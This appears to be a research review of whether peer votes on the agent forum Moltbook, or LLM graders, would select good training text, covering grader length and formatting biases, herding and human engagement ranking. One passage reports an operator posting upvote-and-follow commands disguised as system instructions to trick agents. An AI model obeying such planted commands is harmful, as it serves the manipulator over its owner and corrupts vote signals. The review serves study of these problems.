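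That conclusion is right about downvotes, but the totals make the ten authors look more popular than they were. They wrote roughly 276,000 items and earned about 0.3 upvotes per item, compared with an average of about 0.9 across the whole set. They may have earned less because agents passed over harmful text, or because they mostly wrote comments, which seldom get upvotes. Comparing harmful and harmless posts of similar age, by authors of similar standing, would show whether agents passed over harmful text.

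Selection could still increase manipulative text by favoring topics where it is more common. In the same data, 38% of items about identity were labeled manipulative, compared with 11% of everything else. If identity posts had the 1.58-fold advantage that Wieczorek found for philosophical ones, weighting the text by votes would raise identity's share from 22% to 31% and the manipulative share from 17.3% to 19.7%, even if manipulation itself had no effect on votes. However, the label is loose enough to include anti-human rhetoric and appeals to fear, and *When Agents Talk* warns that it may catch too much.

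Agents rarely contradict each other. Zerhoudi and colleagues' classifier labelled only 0.01% of replies as conflict. That figure is probably too low, since the classifier was trained on human debates and may miss politer forms of disagreement. Feng and colleagues used a language model to look for open hostility, a narrower category, and found it in 3.6% of comments under non-hostile posts and 13.7% of comments under hostile ones.

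For a developer worried about sycophancy, the rarity of disagreement matters more than its association with upvotes. When nearly all replies are agreeable, selecting among them can't make agreement much more common, and a model trained on the unfiltered text would already learn to agree. If anything, posts whose comments contained more disagreement had slightly more upvotes, as the small positive coefficient in the table shows.

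### Do votes change what agents write?

A filter only chooses among existing posts. But if agents also imitate their own successful posts, the whole corpus shifts towards whatever earns votes, and a developer would get some of that shift even without filtering. Feng and colleagues looked for this imitation in the histories of 148,335 agents from 27 January to 28 February.

Feng and colleagues calculated what share of each agent's posts came after its most upvoted one. The share averaged about 60% among agents with the highest karma, fell steadily to about 35% among those with a karma of five, and was erratic below that. They take this as a sign that rewarded agents post more.

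Chance explains the lower figure. If an agent's most upvoted post is equally likely to be any of its n posts, then on average (n − 1)/2n of its posts come after that one. This share is 33% for three posts and always below 50%. The 60% for high-karma agents is above chance, but the audience was largest in the first weeks, so a long-lived agent's most upvoted post tends to be an early one. Most of its other posts then come later, even if it posts at a constant rate.

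Feng and colleagues also compared the posts of 9,214 agents with each agent's persona, the short description it gives of itself. The average similarity in meaning fell from 0.345 before an agent's most upvoted post to 0.256 from then on, and it fell for 71% of the agents.

Something other than votes could easily have caused this drop. Agents often begin by posting introductions, which resemble their author's description. A separate analysis that ignored votes also found that similarity declined over an agent's first week. Minting could have had a larger effect, because a line of token code doesn't resemble any agent's persona. If such a line had a similarity of 0.05, an agent that devoted 30% of its later posts to minting and wrote the rest as before would show the entire average drop.

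The agents' posts also showed little connection to their descriptions, so there was little persona to drift from. Feng and colleagues set a similarity threshold that only 5% of posts and comments exceeded when paired with a randomly chosen agent's description. Only 5.8% of posts exceeded it when paired with their own author's description.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, ran a better test. They divided each agent's history into blocks of, for example, ten posts. Within a block they averaged the meanings of the top 30% of posts by net votes, and did the same for the bottom 30%. They then checked whether the next block moved towards the successful posts and away from the unsuccessful ones:

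NP = [d(next, bottom) − d(now, bottom)] − [d(next, top) − d(now, top)].

Here d is the distance in meaning, and a positive net progress (NP) means that the agent adapted. A control repeats the calculation with the votes shuffled within each block. Shuffling removes only the link between votes and posts, so any drift from the calendar or spam remains.

The real and shuffled results were almost identical, and both centred on zero. Comparing patterns of words instead of meanings gave the same result. So many posts have no votes that the top and bottom groups may often differ very little, so the test could miss a weak response. It is still better evidence than the before-and-after comparison, but an experiment that gave extra upvotes to randomly chosen posts would be more convincing than either.

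MoltNet also reports that 30.4% of posts have a template title, one that occurs at least three times, and 65.6% have no comments. Agents may reuse titles without seeking approval. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) studied agents that took over a small public wiki in June 2026. Each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards. Simple models in which agents copy whatever is in front of them reproduced most of the group's structure, with no votes involved. On Moltbook, the minting posts alone would account for many repeated titles.

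### Who is behind the votes

People may have prompted many of the most popular posts. Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) uses the timing of posts to look for signs of this. An agent acting on its own scheduled check-ins should post at fairly regular intervals, and repeated intervention by its owner should disrupt that pattern. According to Feng and colleagues, Li's results show that humans started many of the viral phenomena. *When Agents Talk* cites Li's estimate that most active accounts may involve human influence.

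Irregular timing also has other causes. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents that were still posting in March and found that 99 had irregular intervals. The busiest agent performed 58,995 actions, typically about a hundredth of a second apart, which no person could do by hand. They attribute the pattern to scripts that work in bursts. Irregular timing could therefore mean either a human at the keyboard or a crude program, though regular timing is still reasonable evidence that an agent ran unattended.

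It is also unclear how many people the accounts represent. Wiz counted 17,000 owners for 1.5 million agents, which suggests very few. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, nearly all with one agent each, and concluded that there were no bot farms. But 71% of these X accounts had neither a picture nor a biography, and the median number of followers was zero, so one person could have created many of them. The Wiz count, in contrast, may understate the number of people per active account, because most of the registered agents never posted. The datasets give only vote totals, so neither count establishes how many independent voters there were.

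Karma is unreliable. In MoltNet, karma scores run up to 14.6 million, more than all the votes De Marzo and colleagues counted on posts in eight months. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, the leading account had a karma of 235,000 and only four posts. A developer who weighted text by its author's karma would be relying on numbers that ordinary voting can't have produced.

Some accounts tried to get upvotes by tricking other agents. *When Agents Talk* describes 5,295 posts published on 31 January, 4,999 of them within a single minute. Most carried the slogan "Karma for Karma". The same operator published another 1,884 posts containing commands to upvote and follow, disguised as system instructions. Another post told agents to run three upvote commands immediately. The study didn't measure how many agents obeyed.

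Moltbook's own checklist, introduced around 1 March, also told agents to upvote everything they "genuinely enjoy". Over the next four days, the share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, while the share of posts with one fell from 62.5% to 60.9%. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the rise in comment votes to the new instruction, but the changes were small and went in opposite directions, so they are weak evidence that it had an effect. Laboratory tests are a better way to find out what agents prefer, because researchers control what a model reads before it votes.

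### What a vote filter would keep

If a developer kept every post with at least one upvote and dropped the rest, 46% of Zerhoudi and colleagues' sample, or about 605,000 posts, would remain. Most of the minting spam would probably disappear, since very short posts seldom get any reaction. The remaining posts would be longer, more often by authors with a following, and perhaps somewhat more often about philosophy and agents' own nature. Harmful posts with at least one upvote would also remain.

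A higher cutoff adds much less information about the text. In the regressions by De Marzo and colleagues, the author's standing and the number of comments together explain 41% of the variation in the logarithm of upvotes. Six features of the comments, including agreement and disagreement, add less than one percentage point to what the number of comments explains alone. The other 59% could include unmeasured qualities of the post, but it also includes luck, purchased or scripted votes, and the effects of early exposure. Among posts with at least one comment and one upvote, the median is about four upvotes, so one owner with five accounts could push almost any post into the upper half.

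A vote-weighted sample would also depend heavily on a small share of agents. In the sample of Zerhoudi and colleagues, the top 1% of agents, about 1,200, received 43.5% of all upvotes. Their writing would make up nearly half of the training text, including any habits that did not earn the votes. Many of these agents may share an underlying model. Only 1.5% of all agents name their model in their profile, but 89% of those name Claude. If the most upvoted agents have a similar mix of models, a developer who weights by votes would largely be training on Claude's existing dispositions, as modified by the instructions of a small number of owners.

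## Controlled tests: what language models reward when they vote or judge

Several 2026 studies changed what simulated agents saw, such as a post's position or votes, and recorded how the agents reacted. They mainly aimed to learn how crowds of agents behave, rather than which writing the agents favor. Tests of language models as graders give better evidence about writing, and a developer would probably use such a grader to measure perceived richness.

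### A simulated forum with peer votes

In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, Usman and Williamson (2026) built a small forum in which 12 agents with different personas discuss one platform policy question for six rounds. Their starting opinions range evenly from strong support to strong opposition. In each round, an agent writes a post of at most 180 characters and updates its opinion on a scale from −3 to 3. It then likes, ignores or downvotes up to five other posts. From the second round on, each agent sees five of the previous round's posts, ranked by likes. The researchers fixed their analysis plan in advance and ran 448 trials with seven open-weight models, all small by current standards.

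The agents' wording converged slightly. The researchers compared final posts with TF-IDF, which scores the overlap in two texts' words from 0 to 1 and gives rare words more weight. Posts by agents that saw the feed were more alike than posts by agents that saw only the topic, by 0.008 in the four smaller models and 0.011 in the three larger ones. Opinions changed less consistently. In the smaller models, agents on one designated side of the question were 3.9 percentage points less likely to stay on that side if they saw the feed, mostly because of one model, Qwen 3.5 4B. The larger models showed no clear effect.

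The control agents saw no posts, so the convergence may have come from agents copying phrases from whatever they read rather than from voting. A control group that saw the same posts in random order would separate the two explanations.

Usman and Williamson also tested whether an argument persuades more when it seems to come from several sources. Either one or four hostile accounts argued for the same side, but each agent always saw exactly one hostile post per round. Four accounts moved opinions 0.057 points more than one did in the smaller models (95% interval −0.009 to 0.125) and 0.040 points less in the larger ones (−0.113 to 0.035). Extra accounts gave no reliable advantage when the number of views was equal. This doesn't show that vote totals on Moltbook can be trusted, because extra accounts there can also bring a post more views.

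The paper doesn't report which kinds of post earned likes, but the researchers published every post and vote, and a record of what each agent saw. Anyone could use these logs to compare the scores of flattering posts with those of other posts, counting only posts that the voters had definitely read, which Moltbook's records don't allow.

### Visible votes

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, used 13 language models to repeat a 2006 experiment on music downloads. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, one population of 1,440 agents chose independently. Eight populations of 720 saw the titles in random order with each song's recommendation count so far, and another eight saw them sorted by that count.

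Showing the counts changed the results for every model. With counts alone, in 12 of the 13 models, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted those of later agents better than the songs' independent appeal did. With sorted lists, this happened in all 13. Among the human participants in 2006, it happened only with sorted lists. In 15 of 16 populations, people also drifted back towards the songs they would have chosen independently, which the models did not do consistently. The comparison with humans is rough because people listened to real songs and downloaded them.

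More capable models herded less. With sorted lists, GPT-5 came close to the human level of herding, while Gemma 3 4B moved more than eight times as far from its independent choices as people did. The strongest models of late 2026 may therefore follow vote counts less than this study suggests, but votes from agents running on cheaper models would still partly repeat earlier votes.

Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) got a null result from a simpler test in *Bias Cascade*. They gave a comment a starting score of 0 or +1, then had 12 agents vote on it in turn. Across eight models, the starting score made no difference in three quarters of the runs. In the rest, the higher starting score raised later votes as often as it lowered them. In the run they describe in detail, all 12 agents upvoted a proposal for longer library hours, even when its score started at −1. Agents that upvote everything can't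 be influenced to upvote more, so the null result is weak evidence that they ignore earlier votes. The uniform upvoting does fit with the rarity of downvotes on Moltbook.

Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, used a small Qwen model to simulate 558 users of the Chinese platform Weibo. The odds that an agent would engage with a post were about a hundred times higher for each one-unit increase in the post's earlier engagement, measured on a logarithmic scale. This is only an association, because the researchers didn't assign earlier engagement at random, and a post that appeals to agents collects likes both early and late.

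In an experiment that varied the instructions, likes made up 4.1–9.5% of actions when the prompt did not describe typical behavior, and 14.5–24.8% when it described liking as the usual form of engagement. Instructions like those in Moltbook's checklist could therefore change the number of votes even if the posts stayed the same.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) found that four of six models tended to conform more when voting was public. On Moltbook, comments appear under an agent's name, but the public data shows only vote totals, so pressure to conform may affect what agents write more than how they vote.

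### Position and author

In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) showed 40-post feeds of real tweets to 13,835 agents, all running GPT-4o-mini. When the researchers put two news posts at random places in each feed, agents engaged with news 0.227 times per feed. When they put the two posts in first and third place, agents engaged with news 1.618 times per feed, about seven times as often. In unmodified feeds, the top three posts received 70% of all engagement.

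People also favour posts at the top of a feed, but they scroll, whereas these agents received the whole feed as one long prompt. The agents' preference for top posts may come from how models process long inputs. It could still matter on Moltbook, where agents also fetch posts as text.

The same study tested the effect of a famous author. When the researchers left the two news posts at random places but attributed them to celebrities with a verified label, engagement rose from 0.227 to 0.347. The experiment supports one explanation for Moltbook's correlation between an author's followers and upvotes, that agents reward the name as well as the post, though the result comes from a single, older model.

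### What graders prefer

In most tests of graders, a model reads two answers and picks the one it judges better. Studies from 2023 found that model graders favour longer answers, but recent results vary widely between models.

Four graders compared summaries of 200 Guardian science articles in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026). The longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. When all summaries had the same fixed length budget, the longer one won 57%. Some of the original advantage may have been deserved, since a longer summary can include more of the article.

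Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested for length bias by pairing answers with expanded versions about 2.8 times as long. A fair grader should have called each pair a tie. The bias score, which is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, ranged from +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B to −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which chose the shorter answer slightly more often. When the short version was an answer cut off partway, each of the five graders chose the complete one at least 88% of the time.

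Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no length bias in 21 graders, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all of them. There are reasons to doubt this result. Llama 3.3 70B had a correlation of 0.001 in this study but a strong bias in Soumik's test. With about 2,400 comparisons, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of 0.01 to 0.02. The verdicts of a grader that rewards thorough answers should also correlate somewhat with length, even if the grader has no length bias.

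Formatting had a larger effect than length. Soumik gave five graders the same content in plain prose and in markdown with headings, bullet points and bold type. Four of them strongly preferred markdown, with bias scores from +0.40 to +0.76, while GPT-4o scored +0.10. On a subset of 30 pairs, those four graders chose markdown 73–97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human annotators.

Evidence that graders favour their own family's text is weaker. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues reported this preference in 2024, but Zarei and colleagues found none overall in the one model they could test, and Soumik found that preferences between Gemini's and Claude's answers didn't consistently follow the grader's family. Agents may still be partial in other ways. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that models conform more or less to their peers' answers depending on the peers' identity.

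Graders may also prefer machine-written text in general. Walter Laurito and colleagues found in *AI–AI Bias* (2025) that models choosing between human-written and machine-written product descriptions, abstracts or film summaries picked the machine-written version more often than people did. This preference would give forum posts an advantage if a developer used one grader to rank them against pages written by people. It would hardly matter within a forum of agents, because nearly every post would get the same bonus.

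The evidence on confident tone is indirect. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where posters say which replies changed their view. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply. Words such as "certainly" made replies slightly more persuasive to people but had no detectable effect on the models. A 2025 study by Dongryeol Lee and colleagues found that graders mark down answers that express uncertainty, so a richness score might penalise hedging without rewarding exaggerated confidence.

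Chen and colleagues also found that people were more persuaded by replies that introduced new vocabulary, while the models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post's wording. The models' preference isn't sycophancy, because all the replies were meant to disagree with the post. But a filter with the same preference would favour comments that repeat the wording of the post they answer.

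*LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to grading a forum. Three models repeatedly picked 10 posts out of 100 real tweets. They favoured longer, more negative and more opinionated posts, and news and social issues were 27.6 percentage points more common among the chosen posts than among the rest. Showing the models each post's engagement figures raised the average number of likes on chosen posts from 2.8 to 7.8.

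The prompt's wording also affected selection. Measured features of the posts explained about 3.5 times as much of the selection when the prompt asked for controversial posts as when it asked for popular ones. When it asked for informative posts, links became a much stronger predictor of selection. None of the prompts asked for depth or insight, so a developer can't assume that a prompt asking for richness would produce the same preferences.

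The order of the two answers can also sway graders. When Zarei and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries of similar length, graders picked a different summary in 24–53% of pairs. Soumik found almost no order bias. A developer can avoid the problem by grading posts one at a time, or cancel much of it by grading each pair in both orders.

### Richness and accuracy

A richness score is most dangerous if graders reward apparent depth even when the content is wrong. Minghao Wu and Alham Fikri Aji found in 2023 that raters preferred answers with factual errors to answers that were too short.

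*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures the problem for questions about images. In the original data, the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, and graders were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers rebalanced the data so that the more informative answer was wrong in half of the pairs, accuracy fell to just above chance. The graders were mostly choosing the more informative answer, whether or not it was correct. If the two accuracies were 65% and 52%, the graders were right about 88% of the time when the more informative answer was correct and 16% when it was not.

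Graders do much better on text with checkable answers. Norman and colleagues tested them on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers, most with one objectively correct answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the correct answer about 96% of the time, compared with 67% for GPT-4o. But these graders were looking for the better answer. Graders asked only how deep or interesting a post is have less reason to check it.

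### Two posts about one bug

Suppose a scheduled job sometimes runs twice. One post explains in two plain sentences that the job's lock expires before the job finishes, so a second copy starts, and recommends a longer lock. Another post is nearly three times as long, has headings and bullet points, and reflects on what repetition means for an agent without lasting memory. It wrongly attributes the problem to the agent's memory file.

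Soumik's study and Norman and colleagues' study share five graders, so combining their results gives a rough estimate of how often the wrong post would win.

| Grader | Length bias | Formatting bias | Accuracy on JudgeBench | Wrong post wins if claims are ignored | Wrong post wins if claims are checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | 84% | 94% | 77% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 | 66% | 86% | 75% |
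| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | 80% | 91% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | 82% | 80% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | 67% | 53% | 36% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's length bias of +0.40 means that the longer post wins 70% of the time if there are no ties, or odds of 2.3 to 1. Its formatting bias gives the post with more formatting odds of 7.3 to 1. If the two biases act independently, a post with both advantages has odds of about 17 to 1, or a 94% chance of winning. The grader's accuracy favours the correct post by about 5.2 to 1, so if the post with both advantages is wrong, its odds fall to 3.3 to 1, or 77%.

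The last column probably overstates the problem, because Soumik measured both biases on pairs that didn't really differ in content, and a grader that spots an error may pay less attention to style. Better graders reduce the risk but don't remove it. A grader with Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy and Gemini 2.5 Pro's biases would still choose the wrong post 44% of the time. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) includes a direct test, which pairs a short correct answer with long, wrong reasoning.

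The remaining biases would shift the result less predictably. A grader's preference for text from its own model family could help either post, depending on which model wrote it. The reflective post might lose some of its advantage if it hedged a lot. Existing upvotes would help whichever post had more, but only if the developer left the counts in the prompt.

### From graders to voters

Experiments with voting agents have mostly varied a post's surroundings, while experiments with graders have mostly varied its text.

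| Influence | Voting agents | Graders |
|---|---|---|
| Visible vote counts | Found in 13 models, with a null result in a smaller test | Found in three models |
| Position | Strong in GPT-4o-mini | Ranges from negligible to strong |
| Famous author | Found in GPT-4o-mini | Follower counts had little effect |
| Length | No controlled test | Found in some models |
| Formatting | No controlled test | Strong in four of five models |
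| Own model family | Tested for conformity, not for votes | Mixed results |
| Confident wording | No controlled test | No effect when models judged persuasion |
| Richness over accuracy | No controlled test | Strong for questions about images |

The agents on Moltbook run on the same kinds of models as the graders, so they probably share some of the graders' tastes. But voters, unlike graders, don't have to choose between two posts. If agents upvote nearly everything they stop to read, as in the library example, a post's length and formatting can affect its votes only by changing whether agents stop to read it. A richness score would then reward polished writing more strongly than peer votes do, and peer votes would depend more on which posts agents happened to see.

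## Human platforms: what engagement ranking favours

Votes on Moltbook show what agents reacted to, but not whether they wanted to see it. On human platforms, researchers can ask people what they want to see, then compare the answers with what those people follow and what a ranking algorithm shows them. Researchers have also measured traits such as anger, warmth and hedging.

### Twitter's ranking and its users' wishes

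An engagement-based feed estimates how likely a user is to like, share or reply to each post, and puts the posts with the highest estimates first. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested how this ranking changed what people saw on Twitter, now X, in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users and recorded the first ten tweets in each user's engagement-based feed and, for comparison, the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated all these tweets in mixed order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like them.

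| Outcome | Engagement feed minus chronological feed (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

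If anger ratings followed a bell curve, the gap of 0.47 would mean that a random tweet from the engagement feed was angrier than a random one from the chronological feed 63% of the time. Users slightly preferred the engagement feed's tweets overall, but they wanted its political tweets less. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement feed kept people on the site longer, so time spent was a poor guide to what users valued, at least in politics.

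The researchers then built a third feed for each user from the same 20 or so tweets, keeping the ten that the user most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Users' stated preferences therefore still favoured text that agreed with them, which matters to a developer who hopes to avoid sycophancy by asking raters what they want. This bias may be partly avoidable. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random, hostile content fell sharply without an increase in tweets from the user's own side.

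Northwestern University (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment with a feed that ranked very frequent posters and toxic posts lower. The feed cut exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before.

### Newer audits of X

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on X in November 2024, just after the US presidential election. GPT-4o controlled 1,120 accounts and played 14 personas. Toxic posts made up 3.9% of the chronological feed and about 5.4% of the algorithmic one. Polarizing posts made up 14.0% and about 18.5%, respectively. The increase in toxic posts was concentrated among left-leaning personas, and right-leaning ones saw no clear change.

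Some of that difference may come from the supply of posts, because the algorithmic feed also includes accounts that the user doesn't follow. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, avoided this problem by looking only at posts from followed accounts. They asked 715 American users about their values, such as caring and tradition, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. The values in followed accounts' posts matched the users' own fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The correlation between users' values and those the algorithm promoted was −0.15. For Republicans, it was close to zero, and slightly positive in a replication.

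Both studies used data from 2024, and X has since changed its ranking. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, explain that X ranks posts by a weighted sum of predicted reactions. In the 2023 version, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. In August 2026, X published weights that cut the reply weight from 13.5 to 5. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that month that angry replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in the feed. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he also said that X had given predicted replies to friends' posts a 15-fold boost in July, and that this had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude.

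Outsiders can't easily check this. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the feed backwards through the roughly 615,000 lines of code in X's public repository, as updated in 2025. They found 13 places where the running system depends on a model, list or setting that X has not published. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect, especially where X had added its language model Grok. Li and Gao put the new weights into a simulation and found almost no change in the order of posts, or in the exposure of posts linking to low-credibility sources. Their result is compatible with Bier's statement, which was about angry posts and a separate boost for friends.

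### Upvotes on Reddit

Moltbook's upvote comes from Reddit. *The Language of Approval* (Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan, 2026) studied 11 million Reddit posts written in 100 communities between May and September 2020. Its analysis of upvotes used about 813,000 of these posts. It compared posts in the top quarter of their community's scores for the month with lower-scoring posts from the same community and day, and adjusted for the poster's past activity and reputation.

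The table shows how the odds of a high score change when a trait increases by one standard deviation. The last column uses the covariance formula to estimate how far selecting the high-scoring posts would move each trait's average. This estimate is rough because it ignores correlations between traits.

| Trait of the post | Odds multiplied by | Approximate shift in the average (standard deviations) |
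|---|---|---|
| Invites broad discussion instead of asking for specific help | 1.43 | +0.27 |
| Easy to read | 1.40 | +0.25 |
| Many conjunctions | 0.92 | −0.06 |
| Toxic | 0.95 | −0.04 |
| Tentative words such as "maybe" | 0.97 | −0.02 |
| High share of questions | 0.71 | −0.26 |

Reddit users rewarded clear statements and penalised questions and complicated prose. They also penalised toxicity and hedging, but so weakly that one round of filtering by upvotes would hardly change either. The researchers call these effects causal, which is right only if they accounted for everything that could influence both wording and votes, such as an attached picture.

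The penalty for toxicity on Reddit seems to conflict with the angrier feed on Twitter. Reddit's communities have moderators and their own rules, which may explain part of the difference. The studies also measured different reactions. A Reddit score mostly records approval, while Twitter's algorithm also counted replies and shares, which people can use to attack a post.

### Liking, sharing and replying

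Törnberg (2026), in *The Politics Attention Makes*, analysed likes and shares separately on X, Bluesky and Mastodon, using between 500,000 and 950,000 posts from each. He trained small language models to predict a post's likes or shares from its text alone, after removing the effects of the author's follower count and the time of posting. He then checked which traits correlated with high predictions.

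People on all three platforms gave more likes to personal stories and to posts expressing affinity, respect or compassion. The partial correlation between personal stories and predicted likes was 0.19 on X, 0.17 on Bluesky and 0.26 on Mastodon. Sharing differed much more between platforms. The table shows partial correlations for shares and views on X, and for shares on Mastodon, where they are called boosts. The X share figures exclude posts with links, because people may share those for the linked article.

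| Trait | Shares on X | Views on X | Boosts on Mastodon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affinity | −0.17 | −0.08 | +0.08 |
| Reasoning | −0.09 | +0.03 | +0.18 |
| Nuance | −0.15 | +0.10 | +0.14 |
| Insult | about +0.11 | near 0 | +0.04 |

A developer who filtered posts from X by shares would therefore get more insults and less reasoning, while filtering by views would keep somewhat more nuanced posts. On Bluesky, people tended to repost neutral, unemotional text. Mastodon has no central engagement algorithm, yet a post's text predicted its likes better there than on the other two platforms. An audience can therefore consistently reward some kinds of writing without such an algorithm.

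The effect also depends on how strict the filter is. On X, predicted likes rose with toxicity up to a moderate level and then fell. But the top 1% of posts by predicted likes and shares combined had a median toxicity of 0.039, compared with 0.065 for all posts. Selecting only posts with very high combined scores could therefore make the selected text less toxic, even though some toxicity raises an ordinary post's predicted likes.

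Replies are the hardest reaction to interpret. Users in the study by Epstein and colleagues mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but their replies showed no such pattern, and for Democrats the relationship was slightly negative. This result is uncertain because only 6.8% of the 961 reactions analysed, or about 65, were replies. Li and Gao, in contrast, treat a reply as a sign of thought. They compared tweets from the 2024 election with similar total engagement. Replies made up 33% of the replies, retweets and quotes on tweets linking to low-credibility sources, and 46% on tweets linking to credible ones. Both findings could be true, because people may reply to a reliable article to argue with it.

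Adding different reactions together doesn't solve this. Li and Gao point out that in a weighted sum, many expected likes can make up for a lack of expected replies. They tried 2,083 sets of weights in their simulation, and 74% gave low-credibility posts a larger advantage than X's original weights did. The sum of upvotes and comments on Moltbook has the same weakness.

### Early votes and retrained recommenders

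Some of a post's success comes from earlier votes influencing later ones. In an experiment published in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor randomly gave some of 101,281 new comments on a social news site a first upvote or downvote. An artificial upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised final scores by 25% on average. An artificial downvote attracted more downvotes, but other readers added upvotes that cancelled them out.

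People thus corrected unfair downvotes but not unfair upvotes. Moltbook has almost no downvotes, so nearly all its votes are the kind that people failed to correct. Agents may follow upvotes more or less than people do. Zheng and colleagues found that a first upvote had no consistent effect on agents, but Hashemi and colleagues found that agents herded strongly when they saw running totals.

*Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues, 2026) simulated feeds that also rank posts by popularity. The simulated agents followed simple rules and were not language models. On a platform where every post could reach everyone, popularity ranking cut the share of posts that anyone saw from 16.9% to 0.2%. The posts that were seen were almost all among the earliest, and their average quality varied widely from one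 run to the next. On a Reddit-like platform, popularity ranking made no difference, because separate communities limited where a post could spread. Moltbook also has separate communities, but agents that read a shared front page partly bypass them.

The other feedback loop affects recommenders that learn from their users. A recommender trains on clicks, but people can only click on what it shows them, so the data can suggest a strong preference that users don't have. Suppose users are equally happy to click on two kinds of post, and one kind happens to get 55% of the clicks in the first week. If the recommender shows each kind in proportion to the square of its clicks the week before, the leading kind gets 60% of the clicks in the second week, then 69%, 83% and 96% in the next three.

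Allison Chaney, Brandon Stewart and Barbara Engelhardt simulated such retraining in 2018. Users' choices became more alike than their real tastes justified, and the users were no better off. In *Ranking for Engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025) develop a theoretical model of the loop between popularity ranking and user behaviour, and link this loop to misinformation and polarization. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a similar loop explains their results. In their explanation, users reply to posts that annoy them, and the algorithm learns to show them more such posts. They haven't tested this, although Bier's account of angry replies supports it.

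A feed that sorts posts by score has no model to retrain, but a curated loop can have a similar effect if people use each new model to run agents on the same forum.

### What carries over to agents

Language models have probably picked up some human tastes from their training text. The clearest example is a dislike of hedging. Reddit users rate it slightly lower, and model graders also penalise expressions of uncertainty. A taste for negativity may be another, since the models tested by Pagan and colleagues chose the more negative and opinionated tweets. The accounts that Morosini and colleagues ran add little evidence, because the study measured what X showed to GPT-4o, not what GPT-4o preferred.

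Anger is less likely to spread among agents than among people. On X, its spread seems to depend partly on people taking offence and arguing back. Agents on Moltbook rarely contradict each other, and they don't get angry, though an owner can tell an agent to act as if it were. Moltbook's records also contain no shares, the reaction most closely tied to insults on X. An upvote is closer to a like, and likes were associated with warmth on all three platforms. If agents give upvotes the way people give likes, a filter based on upvotes would favour friendly, agreeable text over hostile text.

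The reward for easy reading may not carry over to agents. People skip a difficult post because reading it takes effort, and they stop scrolling when they are tired. Morosini and colleagues note that their agents had to process every post, including those they ignored, so the time an agent spends on a post doesn't indicate interest. Model graders often prefer longer answers with more formatting, and longer posts on Moltbook were more likely to get a reaction. Agents might therefore reward the complicated prose that Reddit users penalised.

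A model that learned to write popular personal stories would often have to invent them. People who like a personal story are usually responding to something that happened to the author, and an agent can describe its work but has no childhood or family. Törnberg came close to testing this when he had GPT-5 mini rewrite nine neutral statements in eight styles, then used his models to choose the version with the highest predicted engagement. When the rewrites had to stay close to the original, the predicted gain was small. With looser limits it was four to six times as large, and the chosen versions were more personal and more moralising. In one case, a notice that participants could comment on a consultation became a first-person claim to have submitted a comment, so the selection rule favoured an invented experience. However, nine statements are very few, and no real audience saw the rewrites.

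## Human preference labels: sycophancy, length and style

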